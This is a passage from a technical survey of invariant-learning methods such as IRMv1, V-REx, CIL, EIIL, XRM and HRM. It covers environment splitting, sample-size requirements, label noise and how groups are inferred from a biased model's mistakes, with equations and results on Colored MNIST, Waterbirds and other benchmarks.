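For the shape predictor on Colored MNIST, $\sigma^2$ is about 0.23. With 30 examples per group, noise alone gives it a penalty of about 0.0075, as much as the colour predictor would receive with unlimited data. Noise also adds about 0.0125 to the colour predictor's penalty at that group size, so its total penalty is still larger. But a predictor that gives every image a probability of one half now has an advantage. Its loss is 0.69 on every example, so its risks never vary, however small the groups. Its IRMv1 gradient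 is also zero on every example, because its logit is zero. A heavy penalty on tiny groups can therefore drive a model to ignore the input. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists this collapse to invariant but uninformative features as one way invariance objectives fail.

Lin and colleagues analysed a simplified problem in which V-REx chooses between one invariant and one spurious feature. As the number of examples per environment grows without limit, the probability that V-REx prefers the invariant feature approaches 1. But their Proposition 1 states that V-REx prefers the spurious feature with probability at least 1/4 when the number of environments is at least a constant times $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ here is the total number of examples. The noise level of each feature's losses varies by chance, and V-REx prefers the spurious feature when the invariant feature's losses are much noisier.

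The argument behind the proposition is sound for environments with very few examples, but the $\sqrt{n}$ threshold is doubtful. With $m$ environments, the true differences in risk contribute an amount proportional to $m$, while noise contributes $m$ terms of $\sigma^2 m/n$ each, or $\sigma^2m^2/n$ in total. The two contributions are comparable only when $m$ is proportional to $n$, which means a fixed, small number of examples per environment. The appendix gets $\sqrt{n}$ because it enters the noise as $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where the proof sketch has $\sigma^2/n$. Correcting this doesn't affect the case of one example per environment, which motivates the paper, but the claim that V-REx can fail with about $\sqrt{n}$ examples in every environment does not follow.

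To test the effect, Lin and colleagues kept the 50,000 training images of Colored MNIST and split its two environments into 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024 equal groups. No group mixed images from the two environments, so the experiment tests splitting without merging. Test accuracy fell as the number of groups rose. At 1,024 groups, with about 49 images in each, IRMv1 scored 50.4% and V-REx 51.7%. Seven other invariance methods scored between 47.2% and 58.3%. The proposition describes a model choosing the wrong feature, but a model that followed only colour would score about 10% in this test environment, so these results look more like a drop towards guessing.

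### Time as an environment

Over-splitting happens naturally when the environment is a continuous quantity such as time or age, because every example may have its own value. Users normally cut the range into bins. Wide bins merge values at which the spurious feature behaves differently, and narrow bins leave too few examples in each.

Lin and colleagues measured this trade-off on 2,000 artificial examples. An invariant feature matched the label 90% of the time, and the reliability of a spurious feature changed over time, either linearly or along a sine curve. ERM's test score was 25.3% in the linear case and 36.2% in the sine case.

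| Number of bins | IRMv1, linear | V-REx, linear | IRMv1, sine | V-REx, sine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53.1% | 39.7% | 66.2% | 59.8% |
| 4 | 55.4% | 55.8% | 69.9% | 64.1% |
| 5 | 39.4% | not reported | 56.0% | 65.2% |
| 8 | 47.9% | 46.5% | 59.0% | 68.2% |
| 16 | 30.7% | 44.1% | 56.9% | 67.8% |
| 50 | 27.3% | 42.7% | 42.7% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 25.9% | 41.9% | 41.3% | 63.3% |

With 100 bins of 20 examples each, IRMv1 lost nearly all of its advantage over ERM in the linear case, while V-REx kept much of its advantage. Four to eight bins did best, but the exact ranking of bin counts is unreliable because each figure averages three runs, whose standard deviation sometimes exceeds ten points, and five bins did worse for IRMv1 than either four or eight.

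Their own method, Continuous Invariance Learning (CIL), avoids bins by testing whether the label helps to predict the time once the features $\Phi(x)$ are known. If the features are invariant, the label is independent of time given $\Phi(x)$ and should not help. V-REx and IRMv1 instead compare how well the model predicts the label at different times.

Colored MNIST shows why this works. In its two training environments, colour agrees with the label for 80% of images ($t=1$) and 90% of images ($t=2$). Among red images, the average $t$ is $(0.8 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 2)/1.7 \approx 1.53$ for those with label 1 and $(0.2 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 2)/0.3 \approx 1.33$ for those with label 0. Among red images, the label therefore carries information about the environment, so colour fails the test. Among images of the digits 5–9, the average $t$ is 1.5 for both labels, so shape passes.

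CIL trains two regressors to predict $t$. One, $g_0$, receives only the features, while the other, $g_1$, also receives the label. The penalty is the amount by which the label reduces the squared error:

$$\min_{\Phi, w, g_0}\, \max_{g_1}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(w(\Phi(x)), y\big) + \lambda\Big(\big(g_0(\Phi(x)) - t\big)^2 - \big(g_1(\Phi(x), y) - t\big)^2\Big)\Big].$$

Here $\ell$ is the ordinary loss, $w$ is the classifier and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. Training alternates between a step that improves $g_1$ and one that improves the rest of the model. The regressors learn from all the examples of a class at once, so one example per moment is enough. They also use the order of the times, which is lost when times are put into numbered bins.

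CIL can miss a feature whose relationship with the label changes over time. Lin and colleagues proved that, if the regressors are flexible enough, the penalty is zero exactly when $\mathbb{E}[t \mid \Phi(x)] = \mathbb{E}[t \mid \Phi(x), y]$ for every label. This condition is weaker than independence because it compares only average times. If colour agreed with the label for 90%, 70% and 90% of images in three equal periods numbered 1 to 3, the average period would be 2 both for the images where colour matches the label and for those where it does not. CIL would therefore accept colour, although splitting the data into three ordinary bins would reveal the change. Predicting $t^2$ as well as $t$ would catch this case, and the theory allows $t$ to be a vector. CIL can also make the opposite error and penalise invariant features when the share of each class drifts over time, because the label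 then helps to predict the time whatever the features are, so the class-dependent problem can arise even when the record contains no mistakes.

On the artificial data, CIL scored 61.0% in the linear case and 76.3% in the sine case, higher than every binned result. In the linear case, however, its lead over four bins was smaller than the standard deviation across its runs. On Colored MNIST with 1,024 time values, CIL scored 67.2%, while the other methods were close to guessing. The gains were smaller on a version of Colored MNIST with 1,000 environments and a gradually changing colour correlation, where CIL scored 57.2% and 59.5% in two settings, against 49.3% and 55.0% for V-REx with the best number of bins. IRMv1 scored about 50% on this version in both training and testing, even with two bins, so fine splitting cannot explain its failure there.

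Three real-world data sets let us compare bins directly with the finest available groups. The tasks are to predict whether a house is expensive for its year (tested on houses built later than those in training), whether an insurance claim is fraudulent (tested on older customers), and whether a server is under heavy load (tested on hours of the day absent from training).

| Test accuracy | House prices | Insurance fraud | Server load |
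|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.9% | 72.8% | 57.4% |
| IRMv1, bins | 73.5% | 67.3% | 66.5% |
| IRMv1, finest groups | 75.4% | 52.1% | 66.2% |
| V-REx, bins | 71.3% | 73.2% | 65.9% |
| V-REx, finest groups | 68.8% | 72.9% | 64.0% |
| CIL | 79.3% | 75.0% | 71.3% |

Finer groups substantially hurt IRMv1 on only one of the three data sets. On server load, it did almost as well with one-minute groups of 30 records as with one-hour bins, and on house prices it did better with single years than with decades. On insurance fraud, it lost 15 points with finer groups. V-REx lost between 0.3 and 2.5 points on each data set. CIL had the highest average on all three, but on insurance fraud V-REx with only two bins reached 74.4%, and the gap between them was well within the variation between runs. Binning can thus be nearly as good as CIL when the number of bins suits the data, though choosing that number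 requires some evidence about the shifted conditions.

### How many examples and environments are enough?

An invariance penalty needs enough environments as well as enough examples. Splitting existing data more finely increases the nominal number of environments without adding new variation, and it leaves fewer examples for each estimate.

Ahuja and colleagues calculated how many examples IRM needs when the environment labels are correct. They allow the penalty to be as large as a small slack $\epsilon$ instead of exactly zero. For their linear and polynomial models with a finite set of candidate representations $\mathcal{H}_\Phi$, a sufficient number of examples is

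$$\frac{16\,L'^4}{\epsilon^2}\,\log\frac{2|\mathcal{H}_\Phi|}{\delta},$$

where $L'$ bounds the gradient of the loss and $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure. The learned predictor is then within a distance of order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of the ideal one. Halving that distance means dividing $\epsilon$ by four, which multiplies the number of examples in the bound by 16. The result also requires a number of environments of order $d^p$ for $d$ input features and a polynomial of degree $p$. For ten features and a quadratic model that is on the order of 100 environments, more than most data sets offer. These are sufficient numbers under worst-case reasoning, so a particular data set may need far fewer.

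Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, asks how many examples each environment needs when a model trains by ERM on $E$ environments. The proposed criterion is

$$N \ge \frac{\chi}{2\epsilon^2 E} + \frac{\kappa\, d_{vc}}{\epsilon\, m},$$

where $N$ is the average number of examples per environment, $\epsilon$ is now the target for the excess training loss, $d_{vc}$ measures the complexity of the model class, $m$ describes how clearly the classes separate, and $\chi$ and $\kappa$ depend on the loss, the confidence level and the other quantities. The requirement falls as environments are added but never drops below the second term. With the paper's illustrative values and a target of 0.1, it is about 142 examples for 10 environments, 59 for 100, and never less than 50.

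The proof does not establish this, because it assumes that a single model trained on all environments has an average training loss no higher than that of separate models trained on each environment. The reverse is true, since each separate model has the lowest loss on its own data. Two environments with opposite labels for the same inputs give a counterexample. Any single classifier is wrong half of the time on average, however much data there is, but the bound implies that its excess loss should approach zero. Zheng reports no experiments, and the analysis does not cover invariance penalties, so the formula is not a reliable guide to how finely one can divide a data set.

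A few labelled examples from the target environment could reduce the dependence on environment labels. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) studied this in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, for linear regression where causal knowledge suggests several feature sets that might be invariant. They train a predictor on the source data for each set, then use the target examples to choose among the predictors. With ample source data and a limited shift in the inputs, this works when the candidates' risks in the target environment differ by at least roughly the logarithm of the number of candidates, divided by the number of target examples. Below that margin, no algorithm can reliably match the better candidate. Large shifts make the choice easier because the wrong candidates then make larger errors in the target environment.

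### Noisy class labels are a different problem

Researchers who study "label noise" under distribution shift often consider wrong class labels and assume that the environment labels are correct. Flipping a share $q$ of binary class labels at random in every environment multiplies the gap in colour agreement between two environments by $(1-2q)$, as swapping environment labels does. But flipping class labels also changes the pooled data. With $q=0.25$, the agreement of shape with the class label falls from 75% to 62.5%, whereas swapping environment labels leaves it at 75%. A method that tolerates noisy class labels may therefore not tolerate noisy environment labels.

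Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, found that adding noise to class labels made ERM more likely to rely on spurious features. IRM, V-REx and group DRO resisted the noise better on artificial data, but Qiao and Low found no clear evidence that this resistance made the methods more accurate than ERM on real data.

Some methods for cleaning class labels depend on correct environment labels. Wang, Liu and Plummer (2025), in *Noise-Aware Generalization*, compare an image whose label is suspect with the average representation of each class in the other environments, since a misleading colour or background is less likely to recur there. On rotated digits with 30% of the labels in certain classes flipped, this raised label accuracy from 75.7% to 98.1% and accuracy at unseen rotations from 87.9% to 97.8%. If the environment labels were wrong, the comparison could include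 images from the same environment, which share the misleading feature.

*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) also adds noise to the class labels of training data that has no group labels. It uses a smaller, separate set with group labels to weight each training example, and the noise lowered worst-group accuracy only slightly. The paper recommends spending a limited annotation budget on the quality of the smaller set.

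## How can a biased model's mistakes be used to form groups?

ERM tends to learn spurious features, and the resulting mistakes can help identify them. If a model has learned to recognise waterbirds by the water behind them, most of its mistakes will be waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. Putting the misclassified images in one group and the rest in another creates two groups in which the background has opposite relations to the label. Creager (2023) notes in *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* that a search for informative groups can exploit this tendency to learn shortcuts. The approach assumes that the first model relies mainly on the spurious feature.

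### Environment inference step by step

Environment Inference for Invariant Learning (EIIL), the method of Creager and colleagues, has three steps:

1. Train a reference model $\tilde\Phi$, usually by ERM on the pooled data.
2. Hold the reference model fixed and search for the two groups on which it violates invariance most.
3. Train a new model from scratch with those groups, using IRM, group DRO or another method that needs environment labels.

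The second step turns IRMv1 around. In ordinary training the environments stay the same and the model changes to make the penalty small. Here the model stays the same and the groups change to make the penalty large. Each training example $i$ gets a probability $q_i(e)$ of belonging to group $e$, and the search maximises

$$\sum_{e\in\{1,2\}} \Big\| \nabla_{w|w=1.0}\, \tilde R^e(w\cdot\tilde\Phi,\mathbf q)\Big\|, \qquad \tilde R^e(\tilde\Phi,\mathbf q)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i(e)\,\ell(\tilde\Phi(x_i),y_i).$$

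The algorithm starts the probabilities at random values and updates them using the gradient of this objective. It then draws each example's group from its final probabilities.

For a yes-or-no label $y_i$, let $s_i$ be the reference model's log-odds of label 1 for example $i$, and let $p_i$ be the corresponding probability. The derivative of that example's loss with respect to $w$ is $(p_i-y_i)\,s_i$. It is negative when the reference model classifies the example correctly, because a more confident output would lower the loss, and positive when the model is wrong. Opposite signs within a group cancel, so the objective is largest when one group holds all the correct predictions and the other holds all the mistakes. The second step of EIIL would produce this split if carried out exactly, although a search with a limited number of steps may not reach it.

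Creager and colleagues justify the split with their Proposition 1. They measure how badly two groups violate the invariance constraint by the average difference

$$\Delta=\mathbb E\Big[\big|\,\mathbb E[y\mid\tilde\Phi(x),e_1]-\mathbb E[y\mid\tilde\Phi(x),e_2]\,\big|\Big].$$

Suppose the label $y$ and the spurious feature $z$ are both binary and the reference model uses only $z$. The proposition states that the groups $\{y=z\}$ and $\{y\neq z\}$ then violate the constraint as much as possible. Among examples with $z=1$, every label is 1 in the first group and 0 in the second, and among examples with $z=0$, every label is 0 in the first group and 1 in the second, so $\Delta$ reaches its maximum of 1. The proposition also states a converse, that if the environments differ in how often $z$ matches the label, a model that uses $z$ alone violates the constraint most. The proof covers the converse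 only for environments in which $z$ always or never matches the label.

Creager and colleagues acknowledge that the maximum is not unique. Splitting the data by class label also gives $\Delta=1$, whatever the reference model has learned. Such groups are useless for an invariance constraint because only a representation that determines the label could satisfy it. The gradient objective usually doesn't favour this split. On Colored MNIST, for example, a colour predictor is right 85% of the time in each class, so its gradient is zero in both and the objective for a split by class is zero. The objective does favour the split when the reference model makes all its mistakes in one class.

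### Colored MNIST with inferred groups

The pooled Colored MNIST training set has 50,000 images. If the reference model has learned colour, EIIL should put the 85% of images whose colour agrees with the label in one group and the remaining 15% in the other.

| | Share of images | Colour agrees with label | Shape agrees with label |
|---|---|---|---|
| True environment 1 | 50% | 80% | 75% |
| True environment 2 | 50% | 90% | 75% |
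| Inferred group, reference model right | 85% | 100% | 75% |
| Inferred group, reference model wrong | 15% | 0% | 75% |

Colour's agreement with the label now differs by 100 percentage points between the groups instead of 10. Shape still agrees with the label 75% of the time in both groups because, for a given label, whether shape matches is independent of whether colour matches. In the pooled data, both match for 63.75% of images, which is 75% of the 85% where colour matches. Only shape matches for 11.25%, which is 75% of the remaining 15%.

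Inferred groups can work better than the true environment labels for two reasons. The gap between the colour predictor's risks is ten times as wide as with the true environments, so its V-REx penalty, which is a variance, is 100 times as large (0.75 instead of 0.0075). IRMv1 and V-REx also weight every group's average loss equally, so the 7,500 images in the smaller group count as much as the other 42,500. Under this weighting, colour agrees with the label exactly half of the time and is useless as a predictor. The colour predictor's two risks add up to 2.06 and the shape predictor's to 1.12, so the shape predictor is better even without a penalty. With the true environments, V-REx needed a $\beta$ of about 37 to favour shape.

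Creager and colleagues discarded the environment labels, trained the reference model by ERM and passed the inferred groups to IRM with its published settings. EIIL's test accuracy was 68.4%, compared with 65.5% for IRM with the true labels, 13.8% for ERM and 72.6% for a model that saw only grey images. The standard deviation over ten runs was 2 to 3 points for both IRM and EIIL, so EIIL's advantage over IRM with the true labels is probably real but small. A hundredfold increase in the penalty improved accuracy little because IRM with the true labels was already within about seven points of the grey-image model. With a reference model hard-coded to follow colour, EIIL reached 68.0%, which suggests that the ERM model had learned little except colour.

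### Birds, census records and comments

Waterbirds is a harder test because ERM does not fail completely on it. Creager and colleagues used a network trained for one epoch (a single pass through the data) as the reference model, then used the inferred groups in group DRO.

| Waterbirds | Average test accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.3% | 60.3% |
| EIIL with group DRO | 96.9% | 78.7% |
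| Group DRO with the true groups | 96.6% | 84.6% |

EIIL closed about three quarters of the gap between ERM and group DRO with the true groups. It put most of the waterbirds on land and landbirds on water in one inferred group. Reference models trained for longer worked less well. Creager and colleagues suspect that a network learns backgrounds early in training, before it learns the birds. A fully trained network also fits every training image, so it has no mistakes to group by. These results benefited from settings that Sagawa and colleagues had tuned on more balanced validation data.

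The team built another data set, Adult-Confounded, from United States census records to test predictions of whether a person earns more than $50,000. They resampled the records so that 94% of men and 6% of women have the high-income label in training, and reversed these figures in the test set. ERM scored 31.1% on the test set, a method that learns to give more weight to badly predicted examples scored 61.3%, and EIIL with IRM scored 78.8%. All three figures are optimistic because the team could try 20 settings for each method on the test data.

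CivilComments is a large collection of online comments that a model has to classify as toxic or not, and models tend to do worse on comments that mention certain identity groups, such as religions. EIIL with group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 61.6% to 67.0%, compared with 69.8% for group DRO given a record of which comments mention any of eight identities. Creager and colleagues chose the reference model by its effect on worst-group validation accuracy, and their appendix reports that the chosen model was a constant classifier, one that gives every comment the same label. Its mistakes are all the comments of the other class. EIIL therefore split the comments by class label, so the method amounted to group DRO with the two classes as groups, and the gain did not come from discovering a spurious feature. Such a split can still help group DRO because group DRO has no invariance condition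 to violate and only requires information about which examples have high loss.

### Reweighting the mistakes instead

Some methods give more weight to the biased model's mistakes instead of comparing groups. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains an ERM model, multiplies the weight of the examples it got wrong by a fixed factor, and trains a second model on the weighted average loss. Learning from Failure (LfF) trains a biased and a debiased model together, and gives an example more weight in the debiased model's training when the biased model has the higher loss on it. These methods have no invariance penalty, so their results depend on choosing the right weights. On pooled Colored MNIST, a factor of 5.7 on the mistakes makes colour agree with the label half of the time. Below about 1.9, colour still predicts the label better than shape does, and above 17, the opposite of the colour predicts it better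 than shape does. JTT needs a validation set with group labels to choose its factor. In the experiments of Creager and colleagues, LfF with its default setting reached 90.0% test accuracy but only 15.0% training accuracy, because it had learned to predict the opposite of the colour. Another setting gave 96.6% in training and 30.6% on the test. In EIIL, the penalty adds to the effect of the weights. On Adult-Confounded, inferred groups gave 79.8% with the IRMv1 penalty and 69.2% without it in the same set of runs, while IRM with random groups gave 17.6%.

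### When the reference model learns the wrong thing

Creager and colleagues tested how far EIIL depends on the reference model by varying the share of Colored MNIST labels they flipped. At the usual 25%, shape is a less reliable predictor than colour. Shape overtakes colour in the pooled data when the share falls to 15%.

EIIL matched or beat IRM when more than 20% of the labels were flipped. Between 10% and 20%, it did worse than IRM but better than ERM. Below 10%, ERM did well and EIIL failed. EIIL did well at every noise level when the reference model was the hard-coded colour rule instead of ERM, so the reference model caused the failures, not the later steps.

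When 5% of labels are flipped, shape agrees with the label 95% of the time and colour still agrees 85% of the time. A reference model that has learned shape splits the images into one group where shape is always right and one where it is always wrong, while colour agrees with the label for 85% of images in both. The penalty therefore removes shape and keeps colour, which is right for only 10% of test images. EIIL turns a model that would have worked into one that fails, the same reversal that Lin and colleagues produced with MCOLOR.

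In practice, reference models more often use a mix of features. Suppose a reference model predicts from colour on a random subset of images and from shape on the rest. Grouping the standard Colored MNIST data by the model's mistakes gives the following agreement rates.

| Images on which the reference model follows colour | Colour agrees: group right, group wrong | Shape agrees: group right, group wrong |
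|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100%, 0% | 75%, 75% |
| 80% | 97%, 25% | 80%, 53% |
| 60% | 94%, 45% | 84%, 36% |
| 50% | 93%, 53% | 87%, 28% |
| 0% | 85%, 85% | 100%, 0% |

At 80%, colour still looks much less stable than shape, but shape is no longer invariant across the groups, so it is penalised too. At about 60%, the two features look equally unstable, and below that the penalty falls more heavily on shape. This model of a mixed reference is crude, since real networks don't choose a feature at random, but it shows why the reference model has to rely mainly on the spurious feature and why it can still use the invariant one to some extent, as on Waterbirds.

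A regression experiment by Creager and colleagues showed the same pattern. Their data, like the example from Arjovsky and colleagues, had both causes and effects of the target as features, and they built reference models that mixed the two in chosen proportions. EIIL found the right coefficients only when the reference model relied heavily on the effects. An ordinary ERM model worked well as the reference because the effects are less noisy than the causes, so ERM relies on them more. With this reference, EIIL's squared error in the coefficients was about 0.15, compared with about 0.65 for IRM with the true environments.

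Users without environment labels can't tell from pooled data which row of the table applies to them. Creager and colleagues suggest picking a reference model whose accuracy falls sharply between the training data and validation data that shifted in a similar way to the expected test data. That is a reasonable test, but it requires some of the information that the method was designed to work without.

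### Making the reference model more biased

Later methods try to satisfy the assumption more reliably. The simplest way is to stop training early, on the view that networks learn simple features first and that spurious features are usually the simple ones. *Systematic Generalisation with Group Invariant Predictions* (Ahmed, Bengio and colleagues, 2021) applies the inference step of EIIL to a reference model trained for one epoch, but replaces the free probability for each example with a small network for each class. This network predicts the group from the reference model's features, so examples with similar features tend to get the same group. On three artificial data sets, the inferred groups matched the intended ones for 97%, 98% and 80% of examples. The lowest figure came from objects pasted onto photographs of places, where the spurious feature is more complex than a colour. Clustering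 the examples by their loss alone worked less well.

Their own penalty, Predictive Group Invariance (PGI), compares the groups class by class:

$$\lambda\sum_c \mathrm{KL}\Big(\mathbb E_{Q_c}[p(y\mid x)]\;\Big\|\;\mathbb E_{P_c}[p(y\mid x)]\Big).$$

Here $P_c$ contains the examples of class $c$ on which the bias holds, and $Q_c$ contains the rest of that class. The model's predicted distribution is $p(y\mid x)$, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when two distributions are equal. If the model on average gives threes in the usual colour a 99% chance of being a three and threes in other colours only 60%, the penalty pushes the second distribution towards the first. Because each comparison stays within one class, a different mix of classes in the two groups is not a problem.

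Ahmed and colleagues tested this on a version of Colored MNIST with nine digits to classify, each in its own colour 80% of the time and in unrelated colours otherwise. On a test set where digits appeared in each other's colours, ERM scored 38.7%. With the inferred groups, IRMv1 scored 55.2%, V-REx 71.2%, group DRO 79.2% and PGI 98.5%. Applying V-REx and IRMv1 class by class raised their scores to 80.0% and 61.1%. PGI's accuracy on digits in the usual colours was only half a point below ERM's. An older penalty that matches the distribution of features in the two groups, also applied class by class, scored 97.9%. Simply giving the majority group less weight scored 84.9%, more than IRMv1, V-REx or group DRO in either version, so the benefit of good groups depends heavily on the method that uses them.

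Another tool is generalised cross-entropy, the loss that LfF uses for its biased model. If $p_y$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label, the loss is $(1-p_y^{\,q})/q$, where $q$ lies between 0 and 1. Its gradient is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p_y^{\,q}$. At $q=0.7$, an example with $p_y=0.9$ keeps 93% of its usual gradient and one with $p_y=0.1$ keeps 20%. Examples that the model already fits therefore dominate the training, which strengthens whatever the model learned first. Training the reference model only on the group it fits best, and reassigning the examples after every epoch, reinforces this effect and gives the model less chance to memorise the exceptions. The resulting groups can be used with IRM, V-REx or group DRO, just as EIIL's can. The loss helps when the spurious feature is easy to learn but less predictive than the invariant one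 in the pooled data, which is where an ERM reference misleads EIIL, but it does harm when the invariant feature is the easier one to learn.

### Removing the need to tune

All these reference models require someone to choose a setting, such as the stopping time or $q$. Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023) argue in *Discovering Environments with XRM* that this undermines the whole approach, because earlier methods chose such settings using validation data with human group labels. On Waterbirds, they found that grouping by mistakes gave a worst-group accuracy of 79% when the reference model stopped at exactly the right moment and 68% otherwise.

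Their method, cross-risk minimisation (XRM), trains two networks, or twins, each on a random half of the training data. A twin cannot have memorised the half it did not train on, so a mistake there is better evidence that a shortcut failed. But holding data out isn't enough. An ordinary model gets about 60% of the rarest Waterbirds group right, so its mistakes would leave many exceptions in the majority group. XRM therefore makes the twins worse on purpose. At each step it looks at the prediction for every example by the twin that did not train on it, and replaces the example's label by that prediction with probability

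$$\Big(p-\frac1n\Big)\frac{n}{n-1},$$

where $p$ is the twin's confidence in its prediction and $n$ is the number of classes. With two classes this is $2p-1$, so a prediction at 95% confidence replaces the label nine times out of ten and a coin toss never does. If the prediction equals the label, nothing changes. If a twin confidently calls a waterbird on land a landbird, its sibling will probably train on that image as a landbird, and will rely on the background a little more. The twins reinforce each other's shortcut until, ideally, they misclassify every example on which it fails.

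XRM chooses the settings for the twins that leave the most labels changed from the originals at the end of training. It then puts an example in the second group if either twin misclassifies it. This works for validation examples too, so the next method's settings can be tuned without human group labels. Group DRO and similar methods treat each combination of class and inferred group as a separate group. XRM takes about as much compute as one ERM run.

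The table gives worst-group accuracy for group DRO and for a method that discards examples until all groups are the same size. MultiNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs, and for each pair a model judges whether one sentence follows from the other.

| | Group DRO, classes as groups | Group DRO, human groups | Group DRO, XRM groups | Discarding, human groups | Discarding, XRM groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
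| Waterbirds | 67.3% | 86.5% | 88.1% | 87.1% | 77.7% |
| CelebA | 68.4% | 88.3% | 89.1% | 83.9% | 81.1% |
| MultiNLI | 68.6% | 73.4% | 72.1% | 52.4% | 72.0% |
| CivilComments | 66.6% | 73.8% | 72.2% | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Colored MNIST | 9.9% | 10.1% | 69.7% | 9.9% | 65.2% |
| Average of seven data sets | 61.6% | 70.1% | 78.1% | 65.8% | 70.8% |

With group DRO, XRM's groups did about as well as human ones on every data set except Colored MNIST, where they did far better. XRM's eight-point lead in the average over all seven data sets comes entirely from Colored MNIST, where the true environments are known to be too similar for group DRO. Over the other six, XRM averages 79.5% and human groups 80.1%. The method that discards examples is more sensitive to errors in the groups, and on CivilComments it scored 26 points lower with XRM's groups than with human ones. Group DRO with classes as groups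 scored 66.6% on CivilComments, close to the 67.0% that Creager and colleagues reported for EIIL, which is what we would expect if the two methods were doing the same thing there.

XRM removes the tuning but still relies on the assumption, so on MCOLOR it should discard the invariant feature, as EIIL did. The count of changed labels doesn't prevent this, because it measures how many confident mistakes the twins make, not whether the feature behind them is spurious.

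Wrong class labels cause another problem for every method in this family. Even a model that has learned the right features misclassifies mislabelled examples, and Pezeshki and colleagues mention work that uses confident mistakes on held-out data to find such examples. In Waterbirds, 240 of the 4,795 training images show a bird on the unusual background. If 5% of the class labels were wrong at random, a reference model that follows the background would misclassify 228 correctly labelled birds on unusual backgrounds and 228 mislabelled birds on usual ones. The bird would match the recorded label in half of the images the model misclassifies and nearly all of the images it classifies correctly, so the invariant feature would look unstable. Colored MNIST also has flipped labels but does not expose this problem, because its makers chose each colour to match the label after the flip, which spreads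 the noise evenly over both groups.

### Other ways to form the groups

*Invariant Feature Learning for Generalized Long-Tailed Classification* (2022) replaces the hard split with resampling. After a few epochs of ordinary training, one group samples uniformly within each class. The other samples more heavily from the 20% of each class for which the model gives the correct label the lowest probability, so that these examples make up 80% of the class. The groups overlap and keep the same mix of classes, so a moderately biased reference model can still produce a useful contrast. *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* (2023) trains one predictor for each group and assigns each example to the group whose predictor fits it best. An extra term stops the groups from simply reproducing the class labels, as EIIL's groups did on CivilComments. The paper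 reports more consistent results than EIIL's across different ERM starting points.

In the newer *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery*, Matymov, Tran and Filippone (2025) create environments by transforming the inputs instead of using a model's mistakes. They might rotate the images or change the strength of a colour correlation, for example, and they learn how often to apply each transformation. Adaptive versions of IRM, V-REx and group DRO then average their objectives over the learned distribution. They report better worst-case accuracy on standard benchmarks, including Waterbirds. Unlike EIIL's objective, theirs *minimises* the invariance penalty over the environments as well as over the model. A distribution concentrated on a single transformation would make the V-REx penalty zero without any invariance, and only a term that keeps the distribution close to a preset one discourages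 this. The method doesn't need a reference model that relies on the spurious feature, but the user must supply the transformations, including one that can change that feature without changing the invariant one.

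## How can clustering and invariant learning be made to improve each other?

EIIL forms its groups once, before invariant learning begins, so a poor reference model undermines the learning that follows. In *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2021) proposed alternating between the two steps instead. Their method, HRM, clusters the training examples, learns an invariant predictor from the clusters, and then clusters again using only the features that the predictor left out. A better predictor should leave out more of the spurious features, which should make the next clusters more informative.

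### The maximal invariant predictor

Liu and colleagues first define which representations count as invariant for a set of environments $\mathcal{E}$. The invariance set is

$$\mathcal{I}_{\mathcal{E}} = \{\Phi(X) : H[Y \mid \Phi(X)] = H[Y \mid \Phi(X), \mathcal{E}]\},$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of the remaining uncertainty about the label. A representation belongs to the set if knowing the environment as well would not help to predict the label. A constant representation can qualify, so they look for the member that carries the most information about the label. This is the maximal invariant predictor, $\arg\max_{\Phi \in \mathcal{I}_{\mathcal{E}}} I(Y;\Phi)$, where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which $\Phi$ reduces the uncertainty.

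The training environments $\mathcal{E}_{tr}$ are a subset of all possible environments. A representation that is invariant across all environments is also invariant across any subset of them, so $\mathcal{I}_{\mathcal{E}} \subseteq \mathcal{I}_{\mathcal{E}_{tr}}$. Adding training environments can therefore shrink $\mathcal{I}_{\mathcal{E}_{tr}}$ but not enlarge it, and having too few can leave spurious features in it.

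Liu and colleagues illustrate this with photographs of cats and dogs, each with a background (water or grass) and a photographer's signature (Irma or Eric). If the two classes are equally common, the environments look like this:

| Environment | Share of cats among photos with water | Share of cats among Irma's photos |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 100% | 0% |
| 4 | 0% | 100% |
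| 5 (90% from 1, 10% from 2) | 90% | 90% |
| 6 (90% from 3, 10% from 4) | 90% | 10% |

With only environments 5 and 6 for training, the signature fails the test but the background passes. Splitting these two into environments 1 to 4 makes the background fail too. In this example the animal's appearance determines the class, so a model could ignore the background without losing accuracy. Mistaking the background for an invariant feature does harm when the true invariant feature is noisy, like shape in Colored MNIST, because the background then adds information and the maximal invariant predictor uses it.

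A new environment is useful only if it changes how the label relates to the features the current predictor uses. Liu and colleagues state that without such a change, the invariance set stays the same. That is slightly too strong, because the new environment could still exclude a weaker representation, though not the current predictor.

HRM therefore searches for groups that make the invariance set as small as possible. But the theorem applies to real environments, and groups made by an algorithm may not resemble them. For example, splitting the data by class label excludes almost every representation from the set, including those that are invariant across real environments.

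### Both halves of the loop

HRM assumes that each input variable is either invariant or spurious. A mask $M$ gives every variable a weight between 0 and 1. The predictor receives $\Phi = M \odot X$, the variables multiplied by their weights, and the clustering step receives the rest, $\Psi = (1-M) \odot X$. In the first round, the clustering step receives all the variables.

The clustering step fits $K$ prediction rules $f_{\Theta_1}, \dots, f_{\Theta_K}$ by minimising

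$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{K} q_j\, h_j(\psi_i, y_i)\Big], \qquad h_j(\psi,y) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma}\exp\Big(-\frac{(y-f_{\Theta_j}(\psi))^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big).$$

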